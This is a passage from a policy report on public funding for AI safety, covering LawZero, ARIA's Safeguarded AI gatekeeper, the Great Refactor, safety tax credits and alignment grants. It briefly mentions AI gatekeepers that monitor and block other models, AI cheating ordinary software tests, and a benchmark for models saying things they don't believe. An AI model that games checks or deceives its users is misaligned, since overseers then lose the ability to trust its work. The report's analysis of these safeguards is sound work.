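Governments have nevertheless made large commitments to LawZero. The Logic reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that Canada had signed a letter of intent by the time of an AI summit in New Delhi in early 2026. On September 16, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help set up a Berlin office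 and a computing partnership in Canada. In July, the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing time, which LawZero said it would use to train and evaluate core components. As of late 2026, Scientist AI is a well-funded research project, but companies can't yet buy it in place of a frontier model.

Even a finished Predictor might not replace an agent. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes it as a way to watch and block the models that companies already run. A company using it this way would pay for both the Predictor and its agent, and might even give the agent riskier work, trusting the Predictor to catch mistakes.

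AI that only makes predictions is more likely to substitute for agents in research. LawZero (2025) says it could help with scientific work and drug discovery, where a laboratory may want a reliable hypothesis more than an agent that runs experiments by itself. But customers increasingly pay frontier developers to get tasks done, which this kind of AI can't do.

### Safeguarded AI

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began with a plan closer to a true substitute. In 2024 it set out, through its £59 million Safeguarded AI program, to build a "gatekeeper," an AI system that would use mathematical proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents.

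To apply the method to an electricity grid, for example, engineers use AI to help write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves and a specification, such as a maximum acceptable chance of a blackout. An AI system then designs software to control the grid and looks for a proof that, within the model, the software meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it. The grid operator uses the software only if the proof passes, and keeps a monitor and a backup controller running in case the real grid behaves differently from the model.

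The proof can't guarantee safety if the engineers leave something important out of the model or write the wrong specification. Ammann acknowledges this in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan from May 2026. She writes that as computers take over finding and checking proofs, people will need to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

A grid operator using a gatekeeper would need access only to software that had passed the check, not direct access to a powerful general-purpose model. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency wanted to show that selling AI this way was much less risky than selling access to a general chatbot. It also hoped to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. A customer who switched to the checked software would stop buying the riskier product.

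Commercial progress overtook the plan in less than two years. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the specialized machine learning the system would need. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who then ran the program, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. Commercial models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA canceled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

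The agency later canceled its next round of projects on physical systems, too. The original plan had left open the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that events had ruled this out. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, writes in the revised plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

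The program now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding free tools that would let many AI agents write software and prove that it works as specified. An American military program showed about a decade ago that software with such proofs could withstand determined attacks on real systems, including a helicopter, but the proofs took too much human labor to be widely used. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a provably secure firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A call for teams to build verified components, or to try to break them, closed on July 1, 2026, and ARIA's program is due to end in late 2027.

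Its results so far are preliminary. In one project that ARIA highlights, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses for verified AI. The team is now working with companies to test those uses.

ARIA's spending no longer supports a substitute for frontier models. The tools will become more useful as those models improve. Dalrymple also expects frontier developers to use them in training, because a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than an ordinary software test. Adopters may get much safer software, but they will probably buy more frontier AI to write it.

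### Whether renewable energy is a precedent

Participants in an online forum on AI safety have debated whether anyone has ever steered an industry to a safer but less competitive design. One skeptic defined the strategy narrowly as deliberately developing a new technology because an existing one harms the public. The new technology had to work on a different principle and replace the old one despite being slightly less competitive at the same job. The skeptic thought renewable energy was the obvious example, but a weak one. Nuclear fission worked, but nobody had developed it to protect the climate. Wind power depended on large subsidies. Solar was the best case, but it supplied only about 2 percent of the world's energy, and its price might have fallen without government help.

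The skeptic compared this with billiard balls. Plastic balls spared elephants mostly because they were cheaper than ivory ones, not because people wanted to save elephants.

Another participant replied that renewables supplied about 40 percent of the European Union's energy. The skeptic pointed out that this was a share of electricity, which is only part of energy use. Someone else objected that governments routinely make products more expensive to make them safer, so the question was whether they would accept the added cost for AI. The skeptic answered that adding safety features to a product was different from replacing it with a new design. Another participant thought AI might be easier in one respect, because researchers know roughly what a training run of a given size costs and could try to raise the money.

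The skeptic was right that it is hard to credit solar's success to policy alone, although evidence from wartime weapons suggests that subsidized sales helped make panels cheaper. The skeptic's preferred alternatives have no better record. Fission has cost problems too, and nobody has tried geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) on a large enough scale to show whether it solves the problem.

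Solar power is a more troubling precedent because panels took decades to become cheap, while ARIA had to abandon its assumptions about AI after less than two years. Solar also had the advantage that households can't tell its electricity from coal electricity, whereas a company that switched to Scientist AI would notice immediately that it doesn't take actions. The ozone treaty, which combined substitutes with limits, may be a better model for a substitute that remains less convenient.

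### Defensive technology

A government could also pay for protection against AI's effects without trying to change which AI people choose. This approach grew out of differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2002. According to Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Bostrom wanted to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Subsidies are suited to speeding up the beneficial ones.

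The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues in *Preparing for Launch* (2025) that the order in which inventions arrive can matter as much as the inventions themselves. For example, an AI that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, so a lot depends on whether defenders can repair the flaws first. Companies have some reason to prevent misuse of their models, but not enough to pay for protection that benefits everyone. IFP also thinks researchers have relied too much on keeping dangerous abilities from spreading and have given too little attention to defenses that would work once those abilities spread.

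IFP gives more weight than Bostrom does to the harm from slow progress. It cites a list of missing medical technologies, including a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, that could together save about 3.6 million lives a year. A policy based only on new risks would leave out those deaths. IFP therefore proposes projects to speed up science alongside those meant for security.

IFP also warns against paying for some defenses too soon. Proving all software in critical infrastructure secure would be extremely expensive today, but better AI could suddenly make it affordable. In such cases, IFP recommends that the government track AI's abilities and fix its slow purchasing rules so it can act quickly when the price falls. The experience curve was a reason to buy solar panels early, but private companies are already investing heavily in AI, and its cost will probably fall whether or not a government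 buys early. ARIA's canceled competition is an example of what a government can save by waiting.

Deciding which technologies count as defensive is hard. Nielsen's examples include a missile shield, which protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. Even Bostrom's original paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because it might help with other dangers. A general subsidy for "defensive AI" would therefore invite the same relabeling as a subsidy for alignment. Officials could more easily judge a specific project with a measurable result.

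### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor*, an IFP proposal by Bradley and Sastry with a detailed budget, proposes using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of widely used software before 2030. Much of this software is in C and C++, older programming languages that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Attackers can use these memory errors to steal data or take over a machine. By one estimate, such errors account for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code.

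The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 shows how this happens. A computer could send a server a short message, claim it was longer than it was, and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which might include passwords. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a free security library with only five core developers, and it affected at least half a million servers. The cleanup cost an estimated $500 million or more.

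Rust, a newer language, prevents most errors of this kind by refusing to turn code into a working program if it breaks strict rules about memory. Rewriting old code in Rust used to take years of expert labor, and few volunteer projects could afford it. Bradley and Sastry propose a temporary nonprofit that would choose important but neglected libraries, translate them with AI, test the results, and help users to switch. They give its costs over five years:

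| Expense | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| 43 employees, including benefits and taxes | $69.9 million |
| Grants to the people who maintain the libraries | $10 million |
| Administration | $8.25 million |
| AI services | $5 million |
| Outside security testing and rewards for finding bugs | $5 million |
| Total | $98.15 million |

That is about 98 cents per line of code, of which only 5 cents is for AI. Larson (2025), in *Translating C to Rust*, reports an early test in which an AI system translated a 3,000-line compression program for about $2,500, or 83 cents per line, and the new version ran 1.5 to 3.7 times slower. To fit the Great Refactor's budget, the AI cost would have to fall by a factor of about 17, which is plausible given how quickly AI has been getting cheaper. AI has also become more capable. Ammann cites a test in which a Claude model rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program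 by itself, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

Checking the translations may be harder than producing them. The budget pays for 15 Rust engineers to validate the code. To cover 100 million lines in five years, each would have to approve about 5,300 lines every working day, far too many to read closely. Software would therefore have to do most of the checking by comparing how the old and new versions behave. Bradley and Sastry concede that even extensive tests may not prove that two programs are equivalent.

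They estimate that the project would save $2 billion. The calculation assumes that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities, that each successful attack costs $4.8 million, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix:

average cost of a vulnerability = 0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

Saving $2 billion would then mean removing about 74,000 memory flaws, or one for every 1,350 lines. The proposal doesn't justify that number, and the savings also depend heavily on what share of the flaws attackers exploit. If they exploited only 0.05 percent, the average cost per flaw would be $5,400 and the savings would drop to $400 million, still about four times the project's cost. But the project would not pay for itself if few people installed the new libraries, and Bradley and Sastry identify slow updating and a shortage of Rust programmers as obstacles.

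The Great Refactor asks the US government for $50 million to $75 million of the $100 million it needs, with technology companies contributing much of the rest. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has already given one group of universities $5 million to develop tools for translating legacy code (Barrett-Wilt 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). But The Great Refactor is mainly about applying such tools and getting people to use the results. daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software* lists raising the $100 million among the project's main challenges.

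The project would create a clean substitute in one sense, because a company that installs the Rust version of a library stops running the vulnerable C version. But nobody would give up a frontier model as a result, and the project itself would pay to use one.

In climate terms, defensive technology is adaptation, such as building a sea wall, rather than cutting emissions. A sea wall protects a town no matter which country burned the coal. Similarly, a software library without memory flaws is safer against any attacker, including one using a model from a developer that ignores every safety rule. A government can therefore start without waiting for other countries or persuading developers to change what they sell.

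A defense protects only against the hazard it was built for. Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to turn to other methods, such as tricking employees into giving them access. Some hazards may also move too fast for defenses. IFP supports work on adaptable vaccines and on ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, but expects both to reach people too slowly in the worst pandemics. For that danger, it also recommends restricting access to synthetic DNA by having the companies that make it screen orders and check who their customers are.

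## A tax credit for safety research

LawZero, Safeguarded AI and the Great Refactor all need someone to choose a project before it receives funding. With a tax credit, developers would choose the research themselves and claim back part of the cost, much as solar companies did under the Inflation Reduction Act. Two American proposals describe such a credit in some detail.

### The proposals

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo released in early 2025 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish the findings (with redactions for security), and maintain a public policy on how it manages the risks of its models. The research could fall into any of eight areas: governance, security,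 safety, bias, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and "human-AI collaboration." The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

The group's main example of underspending is OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team for work on severe risks from AI. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, and both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel puts the share the team received at 1 to 2 percent.

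Arbel also wrote a longer proposal with Eyal-Cohen, *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the *SMU Law Review*. They write that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe. They think fear of losing to China has ruled out most regulation, but that a tax incentive could make safety research profitable without penalizing other research. The proposal includes a research credit, a credit for customers who buy safe AI, and a rule that takes back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety programs.

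Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft, lists the spending that the research credit would cover, including alignment research, testing models against attack, training staff in secure design, and interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its answers). Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories that officials can verify, then refine them as the field matures.

Arbel's example of a customer credit is 10 percent per token, the unit of text by which developers usually charge. A business that spent $1 million a year on a certified model would save $100,000 in tax. Arbel expects foreign developers to seek certification too, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for American energy credits. But the credit would also make AI cheaper to use, so its effect on risk depends on how much safer the certified models are. If every leading model qualified,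 the credit would be a general subsidy for AI. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year, but researchers can't yet reliably test one property on the list, resistance to deception by the model itself. Credits for buyers also have a poor political record, as the electric car credit showed.

Taking benefits back would be a weak deterrent. If a developer claimed $35 million and its model then caused a serious accident, the government could demand that money back, but it might be a small part of the damage. A developer that never claimed the credit would have nothing to return. The 2025 draft went further. Its abstract, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, includes "escalating tax penalties for non-compliance." Penalties would deter more, but they would probably meet the same opposition as regulation, and they would be hard to design. In *Taxing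 Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list measurement problems and harm to innovation among the pitfalls of AI taxes, and conclude that each tax has to fit a specific harm.

Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported in March that Americans for Responsible Innovation would press Republicans to include its credit in that year's budget bill. Axios thought lawmakers would accept an incentive more easily than a rule, since Republicans had almost no interest in regulating AI. But Congress used the same bill to cut the clean-energy credits, and the final law contained no credit for AI safety.

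As of December 2026, neither proposal appears to have become a bill. The closest bills pay for training workers. BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 bill that would give employers a credit for 30 percent of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year. The American Action Forum's list of AI bills includes another with a 50 percent credit for cybersecurity training. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax instead. According to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, his bill draws on a plan to have AI companies pay a tax in shares, which would make the public a part owner.

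### What the credit would be worth

Suppose a developer raises its qualifying spending from $100 million to $140 million. A 25 percent credit on the full $140 million is worth $35 million. If the credit covers only the increase, it is worth $10 million.

The memo could be read either way. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, applies the 25 percent to everything an imaginary developer spends, so the previous year's spending is only a threshold. The developer spends $40 million and gets $10 million, but it is unclear whether the $10 million is a credit or an exemption. Haykel describes it as income exempt from tax, which would save only $2.1 million at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, while a true credit would save the full $10 million.

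The same distinction matters for an idea discussed in the forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety*. Developers would be allowed to deduct an extra 50 percent of a safety researcher's salary. On a $200,000 salary, a developer would save $21,000 in tax, or about 10 cents per dollar of salary. The writer saw more problems than benefits in the idea.

A threshold makes the credit very sensitive to small changes in spending. A developer that spends exactly $100 million two years in a row gets nothing in the second year, but spending one more dollar that year would earn it $25 million. A developer could also gain by bunching its research into alternate years. If it alternated between spending $100 million and $140 million, it would earn $35 million every other year, while spending a steady $120 million would earn it nothing. A developer whose spending is growing anyway would collect the credit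 every year, mostly for research it had already planned.

Paying only for the increase avoids much of this waste, but it also removes most of the incentive. Suppose a developer that increases its spending every year adds one extra dollar this year. It earns 25 cents now. Next year's baseline is then a dollar higher, so next year's credit is 25 cents lower. At a 10 percent discount rate, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today:

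0.25 − 0.25 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.023

The extra dollar therefore earns about 2 cents. A developer that plans to cut spending next year would keep the whole 25 cents, since it would have no credit to lose. If a developer's spending is below last year's level, an extra dollar earns nothing now and reduces its credit once spending grows again, so it would do better to postpone the research.

Congress made a similar mistake with the general research credit, which it created in 1981. The rate was 25 percent, and the baseline was the average of the previous three years, so by the same arithmetic an extra dollar earned a steadily growing company only about 4 cents. Congress changed the formula in 1989 so that spending more on research no longer raised a company's future baseline. A safety credit could use a fixed baseline too:

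| What the credit covers | Credit when spending rises from $100 million to $140 million | Value of one extra dollar to a developer that keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| All spending, if it exceeds last year's | $35 million | 25 cents |
| The increase over last year | $10 million | About 2 cents |
| The increase over a fixed $100 million | $10 million | 25 cents |

The fixed baseline is the best of the three, but it would be hard to set for a new company with no history and would go out of date in a fast-growing industry. Once a developer's normal spending reached $500 million, most of the credit would again be a windfall.

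None of these designs helps a developer much while it is losing money and owes no tax. Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable or transferable, which could matter more to young companies than the rate. A developer could sell a transferable $35 million credit for about $31 million to $33 million at 2023 prices for clean-energy credits. Universities and nonprofits also do alignment research, but they would still get nothing because Haykel describes it as a credit for developers of frontier models.

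Even a well-designed credit might not have saved OpenAI's team. Leike complained about compute, and a chip running safety experiments can't train the next product at the same time. If an hour on a chip costs $4 but would bring in $10 when used for a product, a $1 credit doesn't change the decision. Arbel argues that the credit only has to influence where a research director sends the next team of engineers or the next cluster of chips. That is plausible when the choice is close, and safety budgets are small enough that a few such choices would matter. Raising a team's share of compute from 2 percent to 20 percent would take much more.

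### Orphan drugs and ordinary research

Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encourages companies to develop drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. It originally gave them a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials. Arbel points out that drug companies already had plenty of money, as the largest AI developers do, and that the credit changed what they spent it on. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, 10 orphan drugs were approved in the 1970s and 564 from 1983 to 2019.

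The Act's effects can't all be attributed to the credit, because the Act also offered grants, advice from regulators, and seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, Yin (2008) studied new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases and found that the Act led to a lasting increase in trials for the more common ones but had a limited effect on trials for the rarest. Yin's explanation is that a tax credit makes research cheaper without increasing what a company can earn from a successful drug, so it encourages less research when there are few customers.

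Safety research that mainly protects outsiders is like a drug for one of the rarest diseases, because the developer has almost no one to sell it to. The credit would probably have more effect on research that makes a model more reliable for paying customers, but developers already have good reason to do that. The Orphan Drug Act gave companies a temporary monopoly as well as a credit, whereas the memo's publication rule would let competitors use the results for free. That is good for the public but makes the research less profitable.

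Congress cut the orphan-drug tax credit from 50 to 25 percent in 2017, which let researchers study the credit apart from the Orphan Drug Act's other benefits. A student thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (Yang, 2022), linked the cut to fewer drugs in development. This is tentative evidence that the credit itself had some effect.

The orphan category also became very broad. In January 2016, KEI, a group that campaigns on drug prices, noted in its *Orphan Drug Timeline* that 47 percent of 45 newly approved drugs qualified for the credit. Eyal-Cohen, who also publishes as Mirit Eyal, seems to think some of the money was wasted, judging by a paper in progress listed in Eyal's CV (2026), *Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall*.

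Economists have studied general research credits more closely. In *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (2002), Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen compared nine rich countries and found that a 10 percent fall in the cost of research raised spending on it by about 1 percent at first and by nearly 10 percent in the long run. If safety research responded in the same way, a credit worth the full 25 cents per dollar would eventually increase it by roughly a quarter. A developer that had been spending 50 times as much on capability as on safety would then spend about 40 times as much. With the moving baseline, safety research would increase by about 2 percent. AI developers in a race may respond differently from the manufacturers in that study, but their response would have to be far stronger to close the gap that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel describe.

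Some of any reported increase would also come from relabeling. China gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a threshold. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated that about 24 percent of the research these companies reported was really other spending. The memo's credit has a threshold too, and relabeling would be easier because an AI developer would only have to describe other research as safety research, while the Chinese companies had to pass off ordinary expenses as research.

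### What counts as safety research

An orphan drug is easy to define because officials can count patients, but AI safety has no such measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the standard tests of AI safety measure anything other than a model's capability.

They combined the results of 12 ordinary tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score for each model. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

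| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people should prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
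| GCG | It resists attacks that a computer has generated | −28% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked model capability. Most of these scores also tracked training compute, so a developer could raise them just by training a larger model. If the IRS accepted such scores as proof of safety research, the public might pay for the larger model.

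Choosing the right test takes expertise. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Another measure, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. If officials based the credit on the Brier score, they would mostly be paying for accuracy.

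Instructions for using a test properly don't solve the problem either. One bias test includes a set of questions meant only for comparison, and scores on these questions had a 77 percent correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used them as a safety measure anyway. They also name the pursuit of grants as one cause of safetywashing, and a tax credit would give companies a similar incentive.

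A property can improve with capability and still matter, so the study doesn't show that half of safety research is worthless. The Brier score still works well for comparing two methods on the same model. A low correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a test is good. The results come from models at least two years old, and the correlations can change. Some tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 their scores closely followed it. Tax rules based on a list of approved tests would therefore need frequent revision. They would also need another way to judge interpretability, which had no well-established tests for the study to examine.

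A developer could instead test its method on a fixed model and show that safety improved more than capability did. That would be good evidence, but the developer would have it only after the research had succeeded. A research credit also has to cover failed experiments, or it does little to reduce the risk of trying something new.

Researchers have since found better measures for some problems. MASK, a 2025 test, checks whether a model says things it doesn't believe, not whether it is mistaken. In August 2026, Anthropic described a project in which AI agents looked for ways to fix alignment failures. Anthropic chose this work partly because many of the failures already had public tests, such as MASK for deception. It contrasted these failures with problems where people struggle to judge progress, such as supervising AI more capable than themselves. Even for the measurable failures, Anthropic's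 *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* warns that its evaluations are only proxies for real misalignment.

Where no good test exists, the government would have to rely on expert judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines how well experts agree. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

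Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Afterward, they agreed 49 percent of the time. Agreement reached 68 percent only when a researcher felt strongly confident, which was the case in just 65 of 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments in which the two scores were at least two points apart. They estimate that experts agree 77 percent of the time on the 92 pairs that remained.

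AI models did worse on the same 92 pairs. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from chance. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. A reader on the forum where the researchers posted *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

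TASTE asked which of two safety proposals was better, while a tax official would only have to decide whether a project was safety research, which may be easier. But because no one would have to judge quality, the credit would pay as much for a bad safety project as for a good one. Adding a quality requirement would make the outcome of many claims depend on which expert reviewed them.

### Whether gaming the credit would pay

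Arbel accepts that officials would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, and says that *Racing to Safety* includes audits to help with this. But Arbel doubts that developers would cheat much, because they already have strong reasons to invest in capability. An elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy to capability research would be "economically irrational", Arbel argues, and could damage their reputations.

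This is a good answer to the fear that developers would spend safety money on capability, but they could still relabel capability research as safety without diverting any money. Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on safety two years in a row, which earns no credit under the memo's rules. If it then reclassifies $10 million of existing capability research as alignment, its qualifying spending rises to $110 million and it receives $27.5 million without doing any new research. A credit on the increase alone would pay $2.5 million, which is less tempting but probably still more than the paperwork costs. Developers that do more capability research could relabel more of it.

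Reinforcement learning from human feedback serves both purposes, so a developer could honestly claim much of its cost under the memo's alignment category. A company's reputation offers little protection against such claims, especially since the public can't see its tax return.

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel 2025), the earlier draft with Eyal-Cohen, proposed that the IRS require detailed documentation and use industry benchmarks, building on its experience with the research credit. That experience is only partly relevant, because the IRS now has to decide whether a company was experimenting to solve a technical problem, and a safety credit would also require it to decide what the experiment was for. Narotzki notes that tax authorities may lack the expertise and might need extensive retraining or outside help. The IRS would also have to avoid the half of benchmarks that mostly measure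 capability.

The memo's publication rule may be a better safeguard than an audit. A developer that relabeled a valuable training method as safety research would have to show it to competitors, and keeping the method secret could easily be worth more than a 25 percent credit. The developer would lose little by publishing research it was happy to share. The rule would therefore discourage the most commercially valuable claims without requiring officials to judge developers' motives, and outside researchers could check what the public had paid for. The rule's success would depend heavily on its security exception. Some safety findings, such as a new way to break a model's defenses, are dangerous to publish, but a developer could use the same exception to hide a trade secret.

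## Public computing time and grants for alignment research

A grant avoids several of the tax credit's problems. Reviewers read each proposal before the government pays for it, universities that owe no tax can apply, and the government can ask for work that no company would otherwise do. But researchers wait longer for the money, and reviewers sometimes choose badly. Several governments already fund alignment research through grants, and some also give researchers computing time.

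### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund started with more than £15 million. It offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and private investment for companies selling alignment tools. At $3 an hour for a leading AI chip, £5 million in credits would run about 250 chips for a year.

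Demand far exceeded the available money. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about one in 13 of all applicants. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. By the February 2026 awards, new partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department, had added £12 million, raising the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Funding the other 41 finalists at that average would have cost roughly another £18 million.

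Reports of a second round come from the same government announcement, which Granted AI reposted and which said that a new round would open in the summer of 2026. The website for the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely," although the Institute expects to offer other academic grants. So the Institute dropped or postponed a planned second round. The increase from £15 million to £27 million applied to the first round.

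A British package announced on October 24, 2026 gives the Institute £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), though only part of that is likely to reach outside alignment researchers. The Institute has also run smaller programs, and AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes one called the Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Applicants are asked to propose research that would not happen without the grant, a condition that a tax credit does not have. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears after researchers report on their progress, so a small nonprofit would have to cover its own costs first.

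### American programs

The closest American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, is much broader. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 to connect researchers with computing time, data and models, many of them from companies such as NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. In September, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*).

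GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains that the $35 million covers management and coordination, while research and equipment, including chips, need other money. Donors provide much of the computing. According to NSF, the company Voltage Park promised a million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip. That equals about 114 chips running for a year, or about 1,100 hours for each of the roughly 900 research teams and educators the pilot has served, if shared equally.

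Safety is a small part of the resource's purpose. Its goals are to speed up scientific discovery, train workers, increase the use of public and private computing, and "advance AI interpretability, security and trust." The first 35 projects to receive computing time included work on AI safety, but also on medical diagnosis and deepfake detection, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024).

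The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research program on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack, a week before Britain announced its own fund (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). The plan also called for lasting operations and wider access for the National AI Research Resource, and NSF cited this request when it invited bids to run the new center. But the plan attached no sum to the safety research, leaving agencies to find the money. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a proposal from shortly before the plan, suggested that agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds without new legislation. It also proposed a fellowship and small-grant program costing about $40 million a year.

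California's 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, describes CalCompute, a publicly owned computing service for research that benefits the public. The service can't begin until the legislature funds it. The law first requires a report, due on January 1, 2027, on how CalCompute would work. According to the law's text on CounselStack, the report must estimate the cost and suggest sources of funding.

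Even the report that the law requires has had trouble getting funded. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) says that the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May. An independent group then organized the consortium of researchers, with the state agency's approval. One group used Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, to ask for money to write the report.

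In November the same agency recommended using CalCompute to let independent researchers test advanced AI systems. Developers would fund the testing through a surcharge on the fees they pay outside organizations to verify their safety. This would give researchers funding that no developer could withdraw to punish an unwelcome finding, but the budget would shrink if developers bought less verification. Daniel Romo, who directs the consortium, supports the idea but considers safety testing one part of a larger effort to give the public access to AI.

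| Program | Money or computing time | Share for safety | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million in funding; up to £5 million in cloud credits offered at launch | All of it | More than 60 projects funded; applications closed |
| National AI Research Resource | $35 million over five years for operations; donated computing, including 1 million H100 hours | One of four goals | Becoming permanent |
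| Research in the AI Action Plan | No sum attached | All of the program on interpretability, control and robustness | Dependent on agencies' budgets |
| CalCompute | No state money | Not yet decided | Report due January 1, 2027 |

The National AI Research Resource focuses less on safety than the Alignment Project does, but its future is more secure. It has users in all 50 states and, according to NSF, more than 25 private partners, which gives many members of Congress some reason to keep it. The Alignment Project's first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and few of those projects are likely to matter to a British member of Parliament. Two programs are too few to establish a rule, but a government that wants a safety program to last may have to place it inside a larger program with more users.

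### What the computing is for

Some alignment research needs almost no computing. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT have an Alignment Project grant to study how rules and incentives shape the behavior of AI systems, including what changes when a system deliberately forgets. More chips would help little with the mathematics. Universities can also run small experiments on open models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine how the models behave.

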